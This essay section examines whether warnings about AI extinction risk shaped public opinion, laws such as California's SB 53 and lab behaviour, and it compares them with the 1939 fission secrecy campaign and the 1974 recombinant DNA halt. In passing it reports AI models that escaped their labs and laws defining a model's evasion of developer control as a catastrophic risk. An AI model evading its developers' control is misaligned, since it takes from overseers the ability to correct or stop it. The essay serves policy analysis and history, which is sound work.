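In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, the campaigners Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested several messages about AI on 1,063 people to see which made them want to act. Existential risk had the least potential to mobilize people in every demographic group. Jobs and children had the most. They suggest that existential risk did poorly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and have no personal experience of anything like an AI takeover. They also found that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the letters and summits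 of 2023, and rose only in August 2025, after news reports about a teenager's suicide following conversations with a chatbot.

Trippenbach and colleagues add that people who already work on AI safety are unusual in that talk of extinction moves them to act. If they are right, people in the field will tend to overestimate how well their warnings work on others. This difference would also explain how the same message could recruit researchers and founders but fail to build a mass movement.

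Polls can still look encouraging for campaigners. Roussel and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing extinction, and later polling in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries, who ranked AI well below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem, so people who want superintelligence delayed may still vote on other issues, such as the price of electricity.

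A newer experiment, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), studies what kinds of regulation people prefer, such as rules that put safety ahead of innovation. It compares proposed rules, so it can't show whether a warning would make anyone want more regulation.

None of these experiments tested the people who decide what a frontier lab does. The participants were members of the public, and the Harvard audience were people attending a talk. An experimenter could hardly assign warnings at random to the people who run the leading labs, because there are so few of them and they have heard the arguments for years.

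### The executive order and the Bletchley summit

The warnings of 2023 reached governments. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the question of extinction came up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before the British summit at Bletchley Park that November. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement aloud to the parliament, which makes this warning unusually easy to trace from its text to a politician's speech.

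The warnings are harder to trace to a legal obligation. The Bletchley summit produced a declaration and helped persuade companies to publish safety policies, but bound no one. President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, did require any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations to notify the federal government and share the results of its safety tests. But much of the order dealt with other subjects that had worried officials for years, including bias, fraud and lost jobs.

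Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, when few if any models had passed the threshold. The government's testing center, which Biden had also set up in 2023, survived under a new name and still evaluates models that some companies submit voluntarily.

Europe's rules have lasted longer. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT or any of the 2023 letters. Legislators later added a requirement, in force since August 2025, that developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce "systemic risks". A code of practice written to help companies comply lists loss of control among those risks. Warnings probably helped get it onto the list, but ChatGPT had already given legislators a reason to cover these models.

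### A duty to publish and report

California's Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is a better case for judging the influence of warnings, because it deals almost entirely with catastrophe. Since January 1, 2026, large frontier developers have had to publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes the risk that a model evades its developer's control and causes mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage.

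Most leading labs already had frameworks by then, so the duty to publish one changed little for them. The duty to follow it had more effect, because a lab that ignored its own framework risked only embarrassment before 2026 and now also risks a penalty. The reporting duty was also new, since a lab could previously have kept a serious incident secret.

The law is still weak. A lab may loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so in February 2026 the law did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than Anthropic's operating expenses for an average eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

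People who had publicly warned about extinction did a lot to bring this law about. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which organized the 2023 extinction statement, co-sponsored the vetoed 2024 bill. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Senator Scott Wiener, who had written the first bill, used their report to write a narrower one. California would probably have regulated AI even without the warnings, since Newsom signed several laws in 2024 against deepfakes and other present harms. But a law about models escaping their developers' control would have been much less likely.

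But the campaigners did not get what they had first asked for. The new law dropped the earlier bill's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, and mostly made what careful labs already did the legal minimum. Anthropic endorsed it, while OpenAI wanted California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. This outcome fits the milder version of the capture charge, that companies fight demanding rules and accept rules that match their existing practice, but it could also be an ordinary legislative compromise after a veto.

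The same history is evidence against the claim that warnings of AI catastrophe draw political attention away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Newsom vetoed the bill about catastrophe in the same year that he signed the bills about deepfakes.

### Officials who wanted speed, and the 2026 election

Many officials heard the warnings and concluded that AI development should not slow down. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. When the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence that October, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, replied that stopping alone would give China an enormous advantage. It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, which had recently announced more than $53 billion of investment and a plan to reach superintelligence.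 This is a reasonable objection to a unilateral halt, but the campaigners wanted a ban that applied to everyone.

Coxon's resignation in September 2026 produced the widest political reaction. His post passed 150 million views. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Representative Lori Trahan cited the resignations and the models that had escaped their labs in support of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill to create oversight of advanced models. Legislators could cite the recent escapes as well as the warning, so it is hard to say which of the two moved them.

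The administration did not change its position. Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" meant to help China, and Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" and that the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with government could deal with the harms. His department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the time and had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other suppliers. The dispute gave him a reason to dismiss a warning from an Anthropic researcher, but he was also repeating what the administration had said since it took office.

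Officials like these limit what a warning can achieve through federal law. They may even treat it as a reason to race, if they accept that AI will be extremely powerful and reject only the claim that it might be uncontrollable. In Roussel and colleagues' model, these beliefs favor racing because the prize looks certain and the danger looks small.

In September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned that their own models were dangerous and needed regulation. According to ABC News, experts and former government evaluators thought the companies were seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but the result doesn't show whether these warnings swayed many voters. Trippenbach and colleagues' message tests suggest that worries about jobs and children would have moved more people than talk of extinction.

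The change of control may help bills such as the FRONTIER Act, whatever voters' reasons for it were. But a law to slow the labs down would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

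## Earlier scientific warnings: the atomic bomb and recombinant DNA

AI companies have not released the records that would show how warnings affected their plans. Historians know much more about two older cases in which scientists warned about their own research, because they have had decades to read the letters, cables and memos. In 1939 physicists tried and failed to stop one another from publishing results that could lead to an atomic bomb. In 1974 biologists persuaded one another to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different sources. The physicists gave their most important warnings in private, so their case is better evidence of how researchers and governments react than of how the public does.

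### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began thinking in 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases particles that split more atoms. By 1935, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), he wanted physicists in a few friendly countries to share dangerous results only with one another. He expected people to think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he had in mind.

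In January 1939 Szilard learned in New York that scientists in Germany had split uranium atoms with neutrons, a process called fission. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be cautious, which to Fermi meant playing down an unlikely danger and to Szilard meant assuming that the danger was real.

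A chain reaction was possible only if each fission released enough new neutrons. By mid-March, Fermi and Szilard's group at Columbia and Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had each found that fission releases neutrons, and Joliot's group had published. Germany had just occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia. On March 31 one of Szilard's friends cabled Paris to propose that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to prove who had been first, but that the journals not print them until it was safe. Leading British physicists promised their support, a group in Washington agreed to cooperate, and Fermi reluctantly went along with the majority.

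Joliot refused because he believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. He also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, his team might lose the credit and the money it needed to develop nuclear power. A mistaken news story had also convinced the French that the key result was already public in America.

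Joliot's doubts about the pact were those of a player in an assurance game, who will cooperate only if he trusts the others to do the same. The Americans had given him good reason to doubt. Two days after Szilard first wrote to Joliot about secrecy, Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was also working on fission, and did not mention secrecy.

In its next paper, published on April 22, the French team estimated that each fission released three or four neutrons. In Britain, the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government and to start experimenting with uranium in the meantime. In Germany, scientists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programs in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

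Szilard's idea of withholding fission research worked in 1940, though only inside the United States. He withheld a paper on nuclear reactors and persuaded a Princeton physicist to hold back one that suggested a way to make plutonium. Columbia also kept secret Fermi's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. That June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. He promised that authors would eventually get credit, with the original dates. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any government order.

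The secrecy probably mattered, because German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons and spent the war trying to get enough of a rare form of hydrogen to use instead. But Breit's committee restricted only publication. American physicists kept working on fission, and their silence protected what became a weapons program.

### A warning about a rival becomes a reason to build

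In July 1939 Szilard and his colleague Eugene Wigner asked Albert Einstein to help alert the American government. In a letter dated August 2, Einstein (1939) told President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and that a Berlin institute was repeating American experiments.

The letter produced very little money at first, though it is often treated as the start of the American bomb program. According to the official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the Army and Navy provided $6,000 in February 1940, and the first research contract, for $40,000, came that November. By November 1941 the government had approved about $300,000 in total, while a single wartime laboratory at MIT had a budget of several million.

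A stronger push came from Britain in March 1940, when Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only about a pound of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily. In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940), they admitted that they had no information about a German bomb, but reasoned that Germany might be building one because anyone could read the relevant theory. They argued that no shelter would protect a city, so the best defense was the threat of retaliation. Making the material would take months, and it would be too late to begin once anyone knew that Germany had a bomb. They therefore urged Britain to start at once, even if it never meant to attack anyone with the bomb.

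This argument depended only on the possibility of a rival. Frisch and Peierls suspected that the bomb would kill too many civilians for Britain to use it, but still concluded that Britain should build it. The Bodleian Libraries' archive note *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* credits their memorandum with helping to set up both the British and the American projects. According to Smyth, optimistic British reports helped persuade Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, to expand the American program in late 1941. By the end of March 1945, the program had cost $1.49 billion, about 5,000 times the total approved by November 1941.

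Altman made a similar argument to Musk in 2015, with Google in place of Germany, and proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", named after the American bomb program. Frisch and Peierls had the better case, because Britain was already at war with Germany and a British bomb might have deterred a German one. Building a second AI would not provide that deterrence if the danger is an AI that nobody can control.

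The German bomb program was much weaker than the Allies feared. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and they never organized an industrial program. The Allies spent most of their money on the bomb after that, when Germany had nearly stopped competing. They did not know how weak the German program was until about November 1944, when the head of an intelligence mission concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon.

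### Why the work went on

The American program continued after its original justification disappeared. In April 1945 its director, General Leslie Groves, told the secretary of war that Germany could no longer use an atomic bomb in the war. He added that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan" and that the United States had to keep its lead after the war (Groves, 1945, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*).

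Groves's word "always" is hard to reconcile with the scientists' accounts. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whom the museum quotes, describes a gradual shift from building a deterrent to building a weapon for first use. But Groves was describing military plans, which most of the scientists had never controlled, so they could have joined because of Germany while the Army prepared for Japan.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the Manhattan Project on Christmas Eve 1944 because there was no German bomb to deter. His later *Rotblat Account* lists the reasons that troubled colleagues gave him for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most scientists on the project had no moral qualms and were happy to let others decide how to use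 their work. Similar motives could keep people at a frontier AI lab after their original reason for joining no longer applies. *Remembering Joseph Rotblat born on this day in 1908*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, suggests writing down in advance what would make you leave a project.

In June 1945, Szilard and six other scientists in Chicago proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island before any attack on Japan (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945, *The Franck Report*). They argued that if countries could agree to control nuclear weapons, a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an agreement. If no agreement was possible, they said, the United States would do better to delay revealing the bomb, because the arms race would begin no later than "the morning after" the first demonstration.

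The scientists estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later, in 1949. But their accurate forecast did not influence the decision to use the bomb. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) notes that the government's Interim Committee had recommended on June 1 that the bomb be used without warning, ten days before the scientists finished their report. A panel of senior scientists then advised that no demonstration would make Japan surrender, and on June 21 the committee agreed, according to *The Manhattan Project*. The scientists' report was also secret, so it could not create public pressure, and military censors inked out one of its sentences.

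Szilard helped deliver two warnings to the same government. Officials eventually acted on the first, which gave them a reason to build a weapon, but rejected the second, a request to hold the weapon back. By 1945 they also had a finished program, an army organization to run it and more than a billion dollars of spending to justify.

### The halt of 1974

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey tumor virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught a summer course she attended, feared that the bacteria might spread cancer-causing genes and insisted that the experiment stop. Mertz dropped it, and Berg suspended that line of work.

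Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, shows that Berg's laboratory, by holding back alone, left the discovery of gene cloning to others. Stanley Cohen, whose laboratory was down the hallway, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), went ahead with genes that seemed less dangerous. In 1973 they became the first to clone genes this way, using a method that Mertz had helped discover.

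Cohen and Boyer's success made the experiments look easy, which alarmed other biologists. Researchers asked for copies of the plasmids, small rings of DNA that carry new genes into bacteria. Time's *Doomsday* reports that some of them wanted to do the kind of tumor virus experiment that Berg had given up. In July 1974 three leading journals published a letter by Berg and a committee of colleagues, with Boyer and Cohen among the signers. The committee asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment until an international meeting could assess the risks. One type would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would put animal virus genes into bacteria. The committee asked only for caution in other work with animal DNA.

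Many scientists protested the halt, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says they "universally observed" it. This is hard to prove because nobody inspected their laboratories. But academic biologists had little to gain from secretly breaking the halt, because they would have struggled to publish the results.

The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists, along with lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the halt with rules. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* summarizes their two principles, that scientists should design containment into every experiment and match it to the estimated risk. The participants set out four levels of physical containment and kept the most dangerous experiments off limits for the time being.

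The organizers kept genetic engineering of humans and military uses off the agenda, and chose not to invite a biologist who wanted to discuss who would benefit from the technology. Critics still complain that the organizers reduced a social question to a technical one. The narrow agenda probably also allowed the scientists to agree in less than four days.

In the summer of 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, published guidelines similar to those the scientists had recommended. The guidelines did not bind privately funded companies, and by then the research had commercial potential. Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, during the halt, and Boyer had co-founded Genentech in April 1976 to commercialize it.

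In early 1977 a UCSF researcher racing to clone the insulin gene broke the NIH's rules by using a plasmid it had not yet certified. His group learned of the breach on February 4 but went on studying the results for weeks before destroying the material. An observer in Boyer's laboratory reported that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

The strictest guidelines applied to natural DNA, so Genentech avoided them by making an artificial insulin gene. One of its collaborators later said that the controversy had changed their plan. Genentech won the race when it produced insulin in bacteria in September 1978, and the NIH began to relax its guidelines later that year. The guidelines pushed the company toward a method that may well have been safer, but they did not slow it down.

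### The same conditions in AI

People working on AI have borrowed from both histories. Like Altman, the commission that urged Congress in 2024 to fund a race to AGI took the Manhattan Project as its model. The Future of Life Institute followed the recombinant DNA precedent in 2017, when it held a conference on AI at Asilomar and published a list of principles. Unlike Berg's letter, the list contained no request to defer experiments.

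Two cases can suggest what makes a halt possible, but they cannot test it. Both are famous because something dramatic happened, and historians have written less about warnings that scientists quietly followed or ignored. Several conditions favored restraint in 1974, when biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments, so the outcome does not show which of them mattered. The danger seemed smaller after a few years of research, so nobody learned whether biologists would have held back for a decade.

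Comparing 1939 with 1940 is more informative, because many of the same physicists asked for the same kind of secrecy both times. The main difference was the war. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". The physicists also needed cooperation only from Americans in 1940, since wartime secrecy already covered Britain and France.

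| | Fission, 1939 | Fission, 1940 | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to agree | A few laboratories in several countries | American physicists and journals | Biologists worldwide | A few American labs, with Chinese developers close behind |
| Who could enforce it | Nobody | Journal editors | Public funders and journals | Governments, if they pass new laws |
| What they had to give up | Prompt publication | Prompt publication | Two types of experiment | In 2023, training any model beyond GPT-4 |
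| Commercial stakes | Hopes for nuclear power | Small | A patent application, but no company yet | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| What happened | One team refused | The secrecy held | The halt held for seven months | No pause in 2023, and partial ones in 2026 |

In early 1939 only the groups in Paris and New York were doing the crucial experiment, and the plan still failed because one of them refused. Frontier AI is similarly concentrated, since few companies can afford the chips. This makes an agreement easier to negotiate but also means one refusal could undo it.

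AI companies depend much less on outside institutions than academic scientists do. Breit needed only the cooperation of journal editors, because physicists built their careers on publications. The NIH could cut off a biologist's grant. A frontier lab raises its own money and doesn't have to publish anything, so neither pressure would stop it from training a model. Stanford once argued that its patent could make up for a similar lack of leverage by forcing companies to follow the NIH guidelines, but Yi finds little evidence that the patent controlled the technology in practice. For AI, governments would probably have to create that leverage by law, so a halt would depend on politics in a way that Berg's did not.

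Berg's committee also asked for much less than the 2023 pause letter did. Biologists who complied could continue most of their research and knew exactly which experiments to avoid. The pause letter asked labs to stop developing their main product and did not define the threshold. The safety pauses of 2026 were closer to Berg's approach, because OpenAI and Anthropic mostly stopped particular training runs or risky tasks and continued their other work. But a narrow request lets people pursue the same goal by other methods, as Genentech did with its artificial gene. A lab that stopped pretraining larger models could likewise put more effort into reinforcement learning.

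AI differs most from biology in 1974 in the amount of money involved. Boyer and Cohen had no company or shareholders when they signed Berg's letter. Genentech later started its insulin project with an investment of $100,000. By November 2026, Anthropic alone had spending commitments of about $895 billion. Biologists agreed on their rules before the field had attracted much money, and some of them were still breaking the rules within a year of the guidelines' publication. When the pause letter came out, the AI labs were already competing for customers and investors, so their position was closer to that of the insulin researchers in 1977.
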